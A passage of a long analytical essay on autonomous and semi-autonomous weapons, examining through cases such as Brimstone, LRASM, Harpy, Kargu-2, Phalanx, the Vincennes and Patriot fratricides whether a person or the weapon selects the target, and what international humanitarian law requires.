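Britain's Brimstone, an anti-tank missile carried by the Royal Air Force's Tornado jets, changed in the other direction. Originally, the crew sent it to an area where it searched for armoured vehicles by radar and destroyed itself if it found none. The crew knew the area and the kind of target, but the missile's seeker determined which vehicle it hit. In 2008 the air force introduced a version with a second mode, in which someone points a laser at a vehicle and the missile homes on the laser spot. Commanders in Iraq and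 Afghanistan wanted a person to pick each vehicle, and a radar profile of a tank was little help in finding a particular pickup truck on a street full of them.

A laser spot singles out a vehicle without describing it, so a second identical truck makes no difference unless the operator's aim slips. The US Department of Defense directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives laser-guided munitions as one example.

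The radar mode remained useful where the surroundings were simple. In September 2011, Tornados fired a salvo of radar-guided Brimstones at a column of armoured vehicles in the Libyan desert. The crews had picked the column, and the missiles found individual vehicles in it. This amounted to an order to hit *one of these*, and the empty desert left little else for the missiles to hit.

### Three ships off California

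The most public argument about a homing weapon concerned Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). In an August 2013 test off California, a bomber launched one towards an area containing three ships. About halfway there, the missile stopped following its planned route, found the ships with its own sensors and hit a 260-foot unmanned vessel.

The developers said that LRASM had detected all three ships and attacked only the one it had been told to attack. In November 2014 the New York Times reported that the missile had decided which of the three to attack. Gubrud used LRASM as a leading example to argue against the semi-autonomous class. The Pentagon and the manufacturer maintained that a person picks the target. Much of how the missile recognises that target remains secret.

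Both accounts of the test could be true. The crew may well have chosen one ship beforehand, but the missile must still have compared three ships with whatever description it carried. If that description fitted only one of them, the crew's choice determined the result, but if it fitted all three, the missile hit the right ship by luck.

### How the views sort these weapons

Applying each view's test to these uses gives different answers about who selected the ship or vehicle. Most of the entries are inferences, since the tests were not designed with a 1943 torpedo in mind.

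| Weapon and use | US policy | ICRC | Permissive view | Sari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 fired at an escort the crew has detected | Commander, if tactics keep other targets out of reach | Commander, unless noise decides between ships | Commander | Commander, or shared if any escort would do |
| Exocet fired at a radar contact | Pilot | Pilot at launch, missile after losing the contact | Pilot | Pilot at launch, shared afterwards |
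| Anti-ship Tomahawk searching for any warship of a type | Missile | Missile | Crew | Shared |
| Brimstone following a laser spot | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Brimstone searching an area by radar | Missile, unless the crew picked the formation | Missile | Crew | Shared |
| LRASM sent against one designated ship | Crew | Crew, unless a match decides between ships | Crew | Crew |

On the permissive view, the answer is the same in every case, including both of Brimstone's modes, though commanders cared enough about the difference between those modes to ask for a new version of the missile. The view also implies that the Argentine pilots chose the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which is hard to believe if they had meant to hit another ship.

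US government documents are not quite consistent about the opposite case, where a crew has a particular ship in mind but can do little to make the missile hit it. The directive calls lock-on-after-launch weapons semi-autonomous under its proviso about tactics, but the United States submission lists them, with the Patriot air-defence system, among the weapons that "can select and engage targets". The two can be reconciled if the submission describes what the weapons can do and the directive describes how crews intend to use them. But that leaves it unclear what a missile is doing when it picks between two ships in the basket.

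Sari handles this better than the other views. On his account, a missile fired at a preselected target moves toward selecting its own target if the crew widens its release settings so that the seeker may home in on any target of a given class in a search area. Judging by the model, this account needs a small correction, because a busy sea can have the same effect as wider settings even if the crew changes nothing.

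### A miss or a choice

When a missile fired at one ship hits another, we naturally say it failed. The Department of Defense also counts this as a failure, because its definition includes a system's inability to perform as intended and lists decoys and spoofing among the causes. This fits the test drawn from Donnellan. Hitting a ship that fits the description can be a mistake only if somebody meant a different ship, so if such a mistake is possible, that is evidence that a person had picked a target.

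But a failure can also be a selection. A courier who gives a parcel for one Mr Smith to another Mr Smith has failed to carry out an instruction and also picked the wrong man. An artillery shell that falls short has failed without picking anything, because it would have landed in the same place whatever was there. The Exocets are closer to the courier, because after the chaff they steered towards a ship and would have flown on if the sea had been empty.

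It would also be odd to say that the seeker selects a target only when it hits the wrong ship. If two cruisers are in the basket and the seeker can't tell which one the officer meant, it goes through the same process whichever one it hits. Calling a hit on the right ship execution and a hit on the wrong ship selection would make the machine's role depend on luck.

The directive has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to be "the targets of U.S. military operations". The United States gives accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces as examples. A hit on a second enemy cruiser is harder to classify, because the officer didn't intend that shot to hit it but commanders may have been planning to sink it the next day. They might count the strike as a success, and an investigator who looked only at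 the outcome wouldn't learn that the missile had hit the wrong ship.

### What would settle it

Tests on a firing range could answer most of the question for a particular weapon. Engineers could place two similar target ships in the seeker's search area and have an operator pick one for half the shots and the other for the rest, keeping everything else the same. If the hits follow the operator's pick, the missile is carrying out a choice between those ships. If each ship is hit about as often whichever one the operator picks, the seeker or chance is determining which ship is hit. The engineers would have to repeat the test with increasingly similar ships, because almost any seeker can tell a cruiser from a fishing boat.

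To investigate a particular strike, an investigator would need to know which ships the officer would have considered wrong targets, ideally from a record made before the launch, and what else the seeker could have accepted when it switched on. A log of the objects the seeker detected, and how well each one matched, would provide much of the evidence about the seeker. But without a record of the officer's intent, even a perfect log couldn't show whether the officer had chosen that ship and the missile hit it by luck, or whether the officer would have accepted any ship of that kind.

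## How far ahead can a person choose? Loitering munitions

The officer who sends a missile into the box of sea decides once, and the missile then operates for up to two hours. The officer may learn nothing new in that time, and the missile may sink a ship that nobody on the officer's side had heard of. On the permissive view, the decision at launch still covers that ship. Loitering munitions are a better test of this claim than ordinary missiles because they are designed to wait for a target.

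### Two weapons that follow radar signals

The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both destroy air-defence radars by homing in on their signals. A Harpy selects its target, but Sari says that a HARM does not when its crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, because it uses the signal only to hit that radar more accurately.

Before launching a Harpy, its crew sets an area for it to search. They don't need to know where the radars in that area are, or whether there are any. The Harpy flies there, circles and scans for radar signals, comparing any it detects with a library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. If it finds a match, it dives at the source without human approval, but breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. According to figures Sari cites, the Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles after launch,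 while a HARM has only a short flight in which to find its target.

The two weapons also hit wrong targets for different reasons. By the usual account, an American F-4G crew in the 1991 Gulf War fired a HARM at what they thought was an Iraqi gun radar, but it was the tail-gun radar of the B-52 they were escorting. The crew had chosen a particular transmitter and misidentified it. A Harpy's crew can't make that mistake, because they don't choose a particular transmitter. If a Harpy hits the wrong thing, the cause is an error in its library, its matching or the crew's choice of area.

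Some weapons fall between the two. A crew can also fire a HARM towards a known radar site, expecting the radar to switch on during the flight. Britain's ALARM missile, which the Royal Air Force retired in 2013, could climb high above a radar. If the radar went silent, the missile could hang from a parachute for several minutes until the radar transmitted again. In both cases the crew means to hit one radar, but the missile may hit another of the same type if that one transmits first.

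Waiting therefore doesn't by itself make a HARM equivalent to a Harpy. A weapon could circle all day for one known radar and still carry out its crew's choice, as long as it could tell that radar from every other. A Harpy that hits a radar thirty seconds after arriving has still hit one that nobody picked. But during a long wait, other radars can move in or switch on, and the facts behind the crew's decision can change.

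### Choosing during the flight

The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, also makes the Harop, which carries a camera and a data link. While the Harop circles, an operator watches the video, picks a target and can call off the dive. At launch, the crew may know as little as a Harpy's crew does, but a person chooses the target later, while looking at it.

In April 2016, Armenian officials said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying volunteers to Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people. The crew may not have known about the bus when they launched the drone. But if they used the Harop in the usual way, an operator chose the bus before the drone dived, and an investigator could ask that operator what was on the screen. No operator chooses the particular radar that a Harpy hits, so an investigator would have nobody to ask about that choice.

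According to some descriptions, the Harop also has a radar-homing mode like the Harpy's, so you can't always tell from the weapon used in a strike whether a person or the weapon itself picked the target.

### What the duty to verify requires

Sari identifies four tasks in the duty to verify targets under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Someone has to gather information about the prospective target and judge how reliable that information is. They also have to characterise the target in law, mainly by deciding whether it is a military objective, and individuate it, by confirming that what they are about to hit is what they characterised.

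The case for individuation rests partly on the wording of the rule, which refers to the objectives to be attacked and not the kinds they belong to. Sari also points to the ICRC's 1958 draft rules, which required attackers to make sure that an objective both belonged to a category of recognised military importance and was "duly identified". Military manuals support him too. Norway's requires forces planning an attack on a person to locate "the right person", and to identify that person again after losing sight of them. The Danish and Norwegian manuals both require attackers to keep reassessing a target until they strike, even if it is on an approved list. Britain's gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere.

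The duty extends only to what is feasible, and governments differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. If a weapon finds its own targets, somebody has to turn the standard into a minimum match score. That isn't straightforward, because the score measures how closely a signal resembles a stored one. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the source is a lawful target.

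Sari argues from these four tasks that nobody can fully discharge the duty when they activate a weapon that selects its own targets. An officer who has picked a particular ship can complete all four before launch. If the officer instead sends a missile into the box of sea, they can decide that enemy cruisers are military objectives, approve a profile and set the required confidence. But they don't yet have a particular cruiser to individuate, so that task is left to the weapon.

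The same reasoning applies to other duties that depend on knowing the target. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A radar on an empty hill and the same model beside a hospital give off the same signal, but attacking the first could be lawful and attacking the second unlawful. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari describes three ways a weapon could handle this problem. It can send what it senses to a person and wait for an answer, which slows the attack. It can assess proportionality itself, which he thinks is beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever it might harm civilians or their property, which would rule out many of the attacks that armed forces want it for.

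### Harpy and SPICE-250 compared

Sari compares the Harpy with his imagined version of the SPICE-250 guided bomb, which searches an area for types of vehicle, such as self-propelled guns, instead of attacking a target its crew has assigned. The four tasks divide as follows:

| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library, and the weapon listens for signals | People supply the target types, and the weapon searches with its camera |
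| Judging reliability | People set the required confidence, and the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the required confidence, and the weapon compares each image with features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which must then track the same vehicle until it strikes |

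Sari considers the Harpy's share in choosing the target modest. It recognises a target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar signal, and attacks as soon as it confirms the match. The SPICE-250 recognises targets by their appearance, which is a less direct guide. A self-propelled gun has much the same outline whether it is in action, wrecked or on display outside a museum. The bomb also has to track one vehicle among several from detection to impact. Because its software learns what a type of target looks like, Sari worries that a version that adjusted its own profiles or confidence levels would begin to redo the legal characterisation that people were supposed to have finished.

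He may be too generous to the Harpy. A signal can reveal the model of a radar without revealing whose it is. For example, Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a library entry for its radar could match either side's. The crew would have to rule out their own side's radars by choosing the right search area. Whether the Harpy attacked an enemy radar would then depend on what the crew knew at launch about each side's positions, which could change while it circled.

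### Finishing the legal work before launch

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and it wants users to assess every possible strike beforehand. It compares activation to laying a mine, since a 1996 treaty protocol already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. The assessment has to cover the whole area and period of operation, including any relevant changes users could reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits, such as attacking only objects whose legal status is likely to stay the same.

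Sari objects that this position separates legal judgement, which the ICRC reserves for people, from technical tasks, which it lets machines perform. A weapon that gathers signals and checks them against a library does part of what Article 57 requires. He also finds the position hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own view that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers should keep their information up to date during an attack where feasible. If the attack starts at activation, something has to keep gathering and checking information afterwards, and in a Harpy only the weapon can do that.

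Sari concludes that, taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't believe. This conclusion seems hasty, because people can establish a fact about every object a weapon might select without knowing which one it will select. Suppose a crew has good evidence that, for the next twenty minutes, every radar of a certain model in a stretch of desert will be part of the enemy's air defences, with no civilians nearby. They then have evidence about whichever radar the Harpy hits, much as a food inspector who has tested a batch of tins has evidence about the one you open. Sari could reply that Article 57 concerns the individual objects under attack, not batches of them, and that the Harpy still has to match the signal correctly. The ICRC could answer that a correct match only requires the weapon to work as it did in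 testing.

But this kind of evidence can't show which radar the Harpy will hit. If there are five radars in the desert, the crew may know that all five are lawful targets but leave the Harpy to determine which one it destroys. So the ICRC could be right that people can sometimes finish the legal work before launch, even though they haven't chosen the target.

The ICRC and Sari are closer on what to do when a person could check the target during the flight. Sari thinks that, other things being equal, the duty requires human involvement where it is feasible and would give greater confidence than the machine alone. The ICRC says the rules may require an attacker to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce harm to civilians. On either view, a force would need a good reason to send a Harpy if it could use a Harop just as effectively.

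### How quickly the facts go out of date

Sari notes that SIPRI researchers left open how long an assessment made before activation stays valid. That depends on how many places the weapon might strike and how often things change there, so no single number of minutes applies to every case.

Suppose each possible target site has a 20 per cent chance per hour of a relevant change, such as a group of refugees stopping beside it. If sites change independently, the chance that nothing has changed at any of *n* sites after *t* hours is 0.8 raised to the power *nt*. That is 99.6 per cent for one site after a one-minute flight, 57 per cent for one site after two and a half hours, and about 0.4 per cent for ten sites after two and a half hours, by which time at least one site has almost certainly changed. If the hourly chance is only 1 per cent, which might be closer to the truth for warships far out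 at sea, the figure for ten sites after two and a half hours rises to 78 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and many changes wouldn't make a strike unlawful. But the example shows why the ICRC wants limits on duration, area and type of target together, since tightening only one of them may not help much. Supervision can also help. If someone rechecked all ten sites every ten minutes, the chance that nothing had changed since the last check would never fall below 69 per cent, even at the higher rate of change.

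The same problem affects choices of a particular object. The drafters' 1973 commentary on Additional Protocol I warned that observations made during planning might be partly wrong and that circumstances might have changed profoundly since. If a commander picks a particular bridge on Monday for a strike on Wednesday, a school bus may be crossing it when the missile arrives. The commander still chose the bridge, even if the delay made it a bad choice. If the commander instead chooses a description of a target, objects the commander never considered can also come to match it during the delay.

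### Keeping a target after the link fails

In Ukraine, operators have mostly steered small attack drones by live video. Jamming often cuts that video near the target, where the drone is flying low and its signal is weakest. Engineers on both sides have responded by adding small computers that can finish the attack. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame as the drone dives. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target after losing the data link, although operators usually flew them until the final dive.

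In this arrangement, a person chooses the target seconds before impact and the machine carries out that choice. Simple tracking software doesn't need a description of a tank, because it follows whatever object the operator marks, military or not.

The case is harder when the tank disappears behind smoke or trees. Software that can only follow a patch of the picture loses the tank. More capable software may look for something tank-shaped and pick up the first match, which could be a different tank. It has then switched from following one object to searching for a kind of object, possibly within a second or two and without anyone noticing. The Norwegian rule about identifying a person again after losing sight of them addresses the same problem for human attackers, but no one can re-identify the target for a drone without a link.

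In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, people chose targets at several stages. Ukraine's security service planned the attack for more than eighteen months and hid the drones in lorries that carried them close to the bases. Planners could choose the airfields and types of aircraft well in advance, but couldn't know which aircraft would be parked there on the day. Operators picked the final groups during the attack, and the drones could rank targets within those groups.

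If a drone lost its link after an operator had marked a row of bombers, it could have chosen only within that row, provided it could detect where the row ended. If it lost the link earlier and attacked any bomber it recognised, nobody had chosen that aircraft or its group. Public accounts don't seem to include how many drones lost their links, or when. Videos that Ukraine released show some drones very close to aircraft, so those links evidently lasted almost to the end of the flight, but the videos don't show whether a person or the software was steering.

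### What the UN report established about Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition chose people to attack comes from two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. They describe a 2020 offensive near Tripoli in which forces backing the UN-recognised government routed those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, according to the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops.

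Because of that "or", the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had made every strike. The next paragraph says that both kinds of weapon harassed the retreating troops, but neither paragraph gives the time, place or target of any Kargu-2 attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the report doesn't say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

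The panel also wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This could describe either a drone that searches for soldiers by itself or one that keeps following a lorry its operator has already marked. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that it meant something like the first. Turkey gave no response, or no detailed one, to the panel's enquiries about arms supplies, so the panel had little help in finding out more.

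Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone could make autonomous strikes. According to Just Security, STM says an operator is meant to carry out the entire precision strike. Yet The Independent reported that STM itself says the Kargu uses machine learning to classify objects in order to "select and engage targets". Both statements could be true if the software proposes targets and an operator approves them. But STM has commercial reasons to emphasize the drone's capabilities to buyers and its limits to everyone else, and neither statement shows how the drone was set up in Libya. The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was there, but weak evidence that one chose its own target.

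### Russia's V2U

More physical evidence exists for the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian forces have recovered and examined. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's defence intelligence agency as saying the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". At the time, the drone was in use on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine.

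The parts fit that description, but they alone can't show whether the software looks for targets, helps the drone navigate, or does both. The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a good camera, a module for running AI software and a 128-gigabyte drive that can hold images loaded before the flight. By comparing the ground below with those images, the drone can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the same camera and computer could also look for targets, if the drone's makers have trained its software well enough.

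An operator can also fly the V2U manually over a mobile phone network, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. So when a V2U hits a vehicle, a person may have steered it there, even if the drone can choose its own targets. The intelligence agency published its findings on a sanctions website concerned mainly with foreign components. It documented the parts in detail but published much less evidence for its claim about how the drone selects targets.

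### How often weapons choose unaided

Nobody appears to have published a count of strikes in which a loitering munition chose its target unaided. People disagree about whether such strikes happen at all, partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* reported on 25 August 2026 that the two organisations hadn't confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. But the ICRC's March position paper calls their use in armed conflict "already a reality" and counts some loitering munitions among them. The news report presumably used a narrower definition than the ICRC's, which also covers mines and the automatic guns on warships.

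Just Security found no reports that the United States fields offensive weapons that choose their own targets, and no official statement that it doesn't.

A count would also have to be of strikes rather than weapons, because users may not let a drone choose a target even if it can, and a drone that is allowed to search an area may run out of battery before it finds anything.

### Records that could settle a disputed strike

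Suppose a drone like the V2U hits a lorry, and the two sides disagree about whether an operator or the drone chose it. The file the crew loaded before launch would show the area, time limit and types of target they had authorised, and whether the drone could attack without approval. It wouldn't show who chose the lorry, because a crew that had authorised the drone to attack on its own might still have steered it by hand.

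To establish whether a person picked the lorry, an investigator would need the operator's command marking it, the time of that command, and the video frame on the screen. The drone's tracking log would show whether it followed the same object from that moment until impact. If it did, a person picked the lorry. If the log shows a gap and then a new detection, the investigator could use the length of the gap and the number of similar lorries nearby to judge how likely it is that the drone switched to another one. If nobody marked anything and the drone dived as soon as it detected a match, no person picked the lorry.

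Most of this evidence is hard to get. The operator's equipment can record commands and video only until the link fails. After that, the only log is on the drone, which is about to explode. Investigators might learn more from drones that fail to explode, although these show how the software works, not what another drone did. Armed forces could still keep the launch file and the last video frames from every flight, which would often show whether an operator had marked a target before the link failed.

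## Does approval count as choosing? Air defence and machine nominations

Nobody takes part when a Harpy dives at a radar. Many other weapons have a person at a console, and the four views differ on what that person must do to count as selecting the target.

Suppose the officer's own ship comes under missile attack in the strait. The officer could switch the ship's guns to automatic an hour beforehand, watch them fire without pressing the stop button, or approve a contact that the system proposes. Under US policy, only approving the contact counts as selecting the target, because a weapon that fires by itself is autonomous even when supervised. The ICRC's test gives the same answer if the approval actually determines what the weapon strikes. On the permissive view, the officer selected the target in all three cases. Sari would presumably give the officer a larger share for approving a contact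 than for switching on the guns. Britain once defended the Phalanx gun by saying that a person authorises its release, but the strength of that defence depends on what authorising involves.

An officer can approve a contact as a target while knowing little about it and having only seconds to think. Air defence crews have worked under these conditions for more than forty years, and official inquiries into their mistakes give unusually detailed accounts of what each person knew and when.

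### Five seconds with Phalanx

Sari notes that once the crew switches Phalanx to automatic, the radar-guided gun searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input. Its computer tests whether a contact is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. Phalanx doesn't check whether the contact is friendly. A second radar follows the most urgent contact that passes these tests, and the gun corrects its aim by tracking both the target and its own bullets.

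The gun is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) cite response times of around six seconds, from detection to engagement, for several comparable weapons. In that time a person can press a stop button but can learn almost nothing new. The crew makes the useful decisions earlier, when it sets the speed limits and considers which friendly aircraft might come near.

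In February 1991, off Kuwait, the American frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* fired chaff to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff, though nobody had ordered it to fire at any particular target, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

A person who orders a weapon to fire does not always choose what it hits. In June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target across the Pacific for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* to practise shooting at. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage. The officer had chosen the towed target, but the gun hit the aircraft, which also passed its tests for a target. The officer was responsible for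 firing too early but had not chosen the aircraft. When a person approves a shot, it matters whether the approval covers one object or just permits the weapon to start firing.

### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. A crew can operate it manually, designating each target and ordering each launch, or write rules based on features such as speed, altitude, heading and distance. In its most automatic setting, Aegis fires at any contact that matches an active rule unless someone stops it. If a missile comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. At three times that speed, the crew has about 28 seconds.

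On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. People decided to fire. The main official account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. The crew labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then detected a transponder signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner wasn't sending that signal, but the operator had left the equipment set to the range of the airfield, so it may have picked up another aircraft there. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial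 flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, although it was actually climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly. Crowe wrote that the system performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types, which was still left to human judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe himself had at first announced that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, and that the inquiry contradicted him on both points.

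Rogers clearly chose that aircraft, although he was badly wrong about what it was. He didn't read the altitude himself, and Crowe argued that a captain in battle can't double-check everything and has to rely on the crew. If someone can choose a target based on a subordinate's report, relying on a computer's output doesn't by itself rule out a choice.

Bode and Watts describe how the captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was exchanging data with the *Vincennes*, had the same radar data but judged that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane and held fire. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, whose ship was in a gunfight and whose crew were giving him false reports, but it makes it hard to argue that the available information left no alternative to firing.

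The software may have contributed to the false reports. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American A-6 landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft losing height. The inquiry couldn't fully explain the mistake, but Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Pentagon ordered changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, but disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accident to how the Navy acquired and developed the software.

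Crowe's defence of the captain also raises a problem with relying on approval. He thought the F-14 label probably made no difference, because without it the contact would have stayed "assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it in much the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". The captain formally had to approve the launch, but the crew was going to fire unless somebody cleared the aircraft, so his approval worked much like a decision not to use a veto.

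### Two aircraft in eleven days

Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile system, can also work with or without approval. In semi-automatic mode it won't fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the system's computer classifies each contact as an aircraft or a type of missile, mainly by how it flies and where it came from.

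Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks this much automation made sense for Safeguard, which would have faced few friendly aircraft at that height. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many. He also found that its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

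On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and displayed a symbol showing it coming straight at the battery's crew. They interrogated it electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

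The board of inquiry blamed several things that the battery's crew didn't control. The classification criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left them without a full picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

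Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and speed were probably enough to cause the accident. The British summary doesn't name the mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile. The summary seems to be the better evidence, because the board had American witness statements and shared information with the US Army's investigators. So a person apparently approved the shot, but mainly because of a label the machine had supplied.

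After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to get a second look at each target by keeping the launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, apparently because of interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

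No one clearly selected the F/A-18 as a target. The officer didn't mean to fire, the computer had classified a false track, and the seeker guided the missile into an aircraft that happened to be there. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile after launch, but Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted. The safeguard failed because it gave a person control of the launchers without making clear that readying them would authorise an attack.

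### Why so many alarms were false

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But during those 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a rare error can cause a large share of the alarms. If Patriot misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. In fact, two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. An operator who simply trusted the system would have been right most of the time, which is part of why such trust is hard to overcome.

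The Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and said it suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews fought. It recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. Poor identification equipment and weak communications also contributed, so a longer pause before firing might not have helped a crew that had no way to get more information.

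### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, according to Bode and Watts. Hawley writes that the equivalent requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defence, and that officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have lowered the standard of human control that armed forces consider acceptable. Engineers automated one task after another, and operators moved from controlling weapons to watching them. No government had to announce that a few seconds of supervision was enough, because at least 89 states already operated air defence systems and diplomats mostly treated them as unproblematic. Bode and Watts would require operators to understand how the system picks targets,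 know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the system proposes.

Bode and Watts don't think manual control solves the problem. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Bode and Watts, the crew was probably using its Tor-M1 missile system manually. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and tried to get authorisation but couldn't get through. That was less time than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado, even though the operator had to make the decision to fire.

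One reply is that missile defence leaves no time for anything better. War on the Rocks published an argument that keeping a human in the loop sometimes works less well than leaving one out, with ship self-defence as an example. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, agrees that defending against a mass of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because operators who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed. Sari adds that armed forces have so far mostly used these systems against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

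This is a strong argument for allowing automatic defence, but it explains why nobody can choose each target, so it hardly shows that the person at the console has chosen them. A sailor who switches on Phalanx to save the ship may be right to do so, but the gun still determines which object it fires at.

The evidence that standards have fallen is less conclusive. Bode and Watts concentrate on well-known disasters, and nobody seems to have counted the times an operator stopped a bad shot. The United States also tightened its rules after 2003. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought training was still too short, and operational tests continued to produce similar mistakes. Air defence may therefore have accustomed governments to weak human control without persuading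 everyone that it was good enough.

### Habsora and Lavender

In all these cases the computer was part of a weapon. In Gaza, the Israeli army has used software that proposes targets for people to attack with separate weapons. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the most detailed accounts, relying largely on anonymous intelligence officers.

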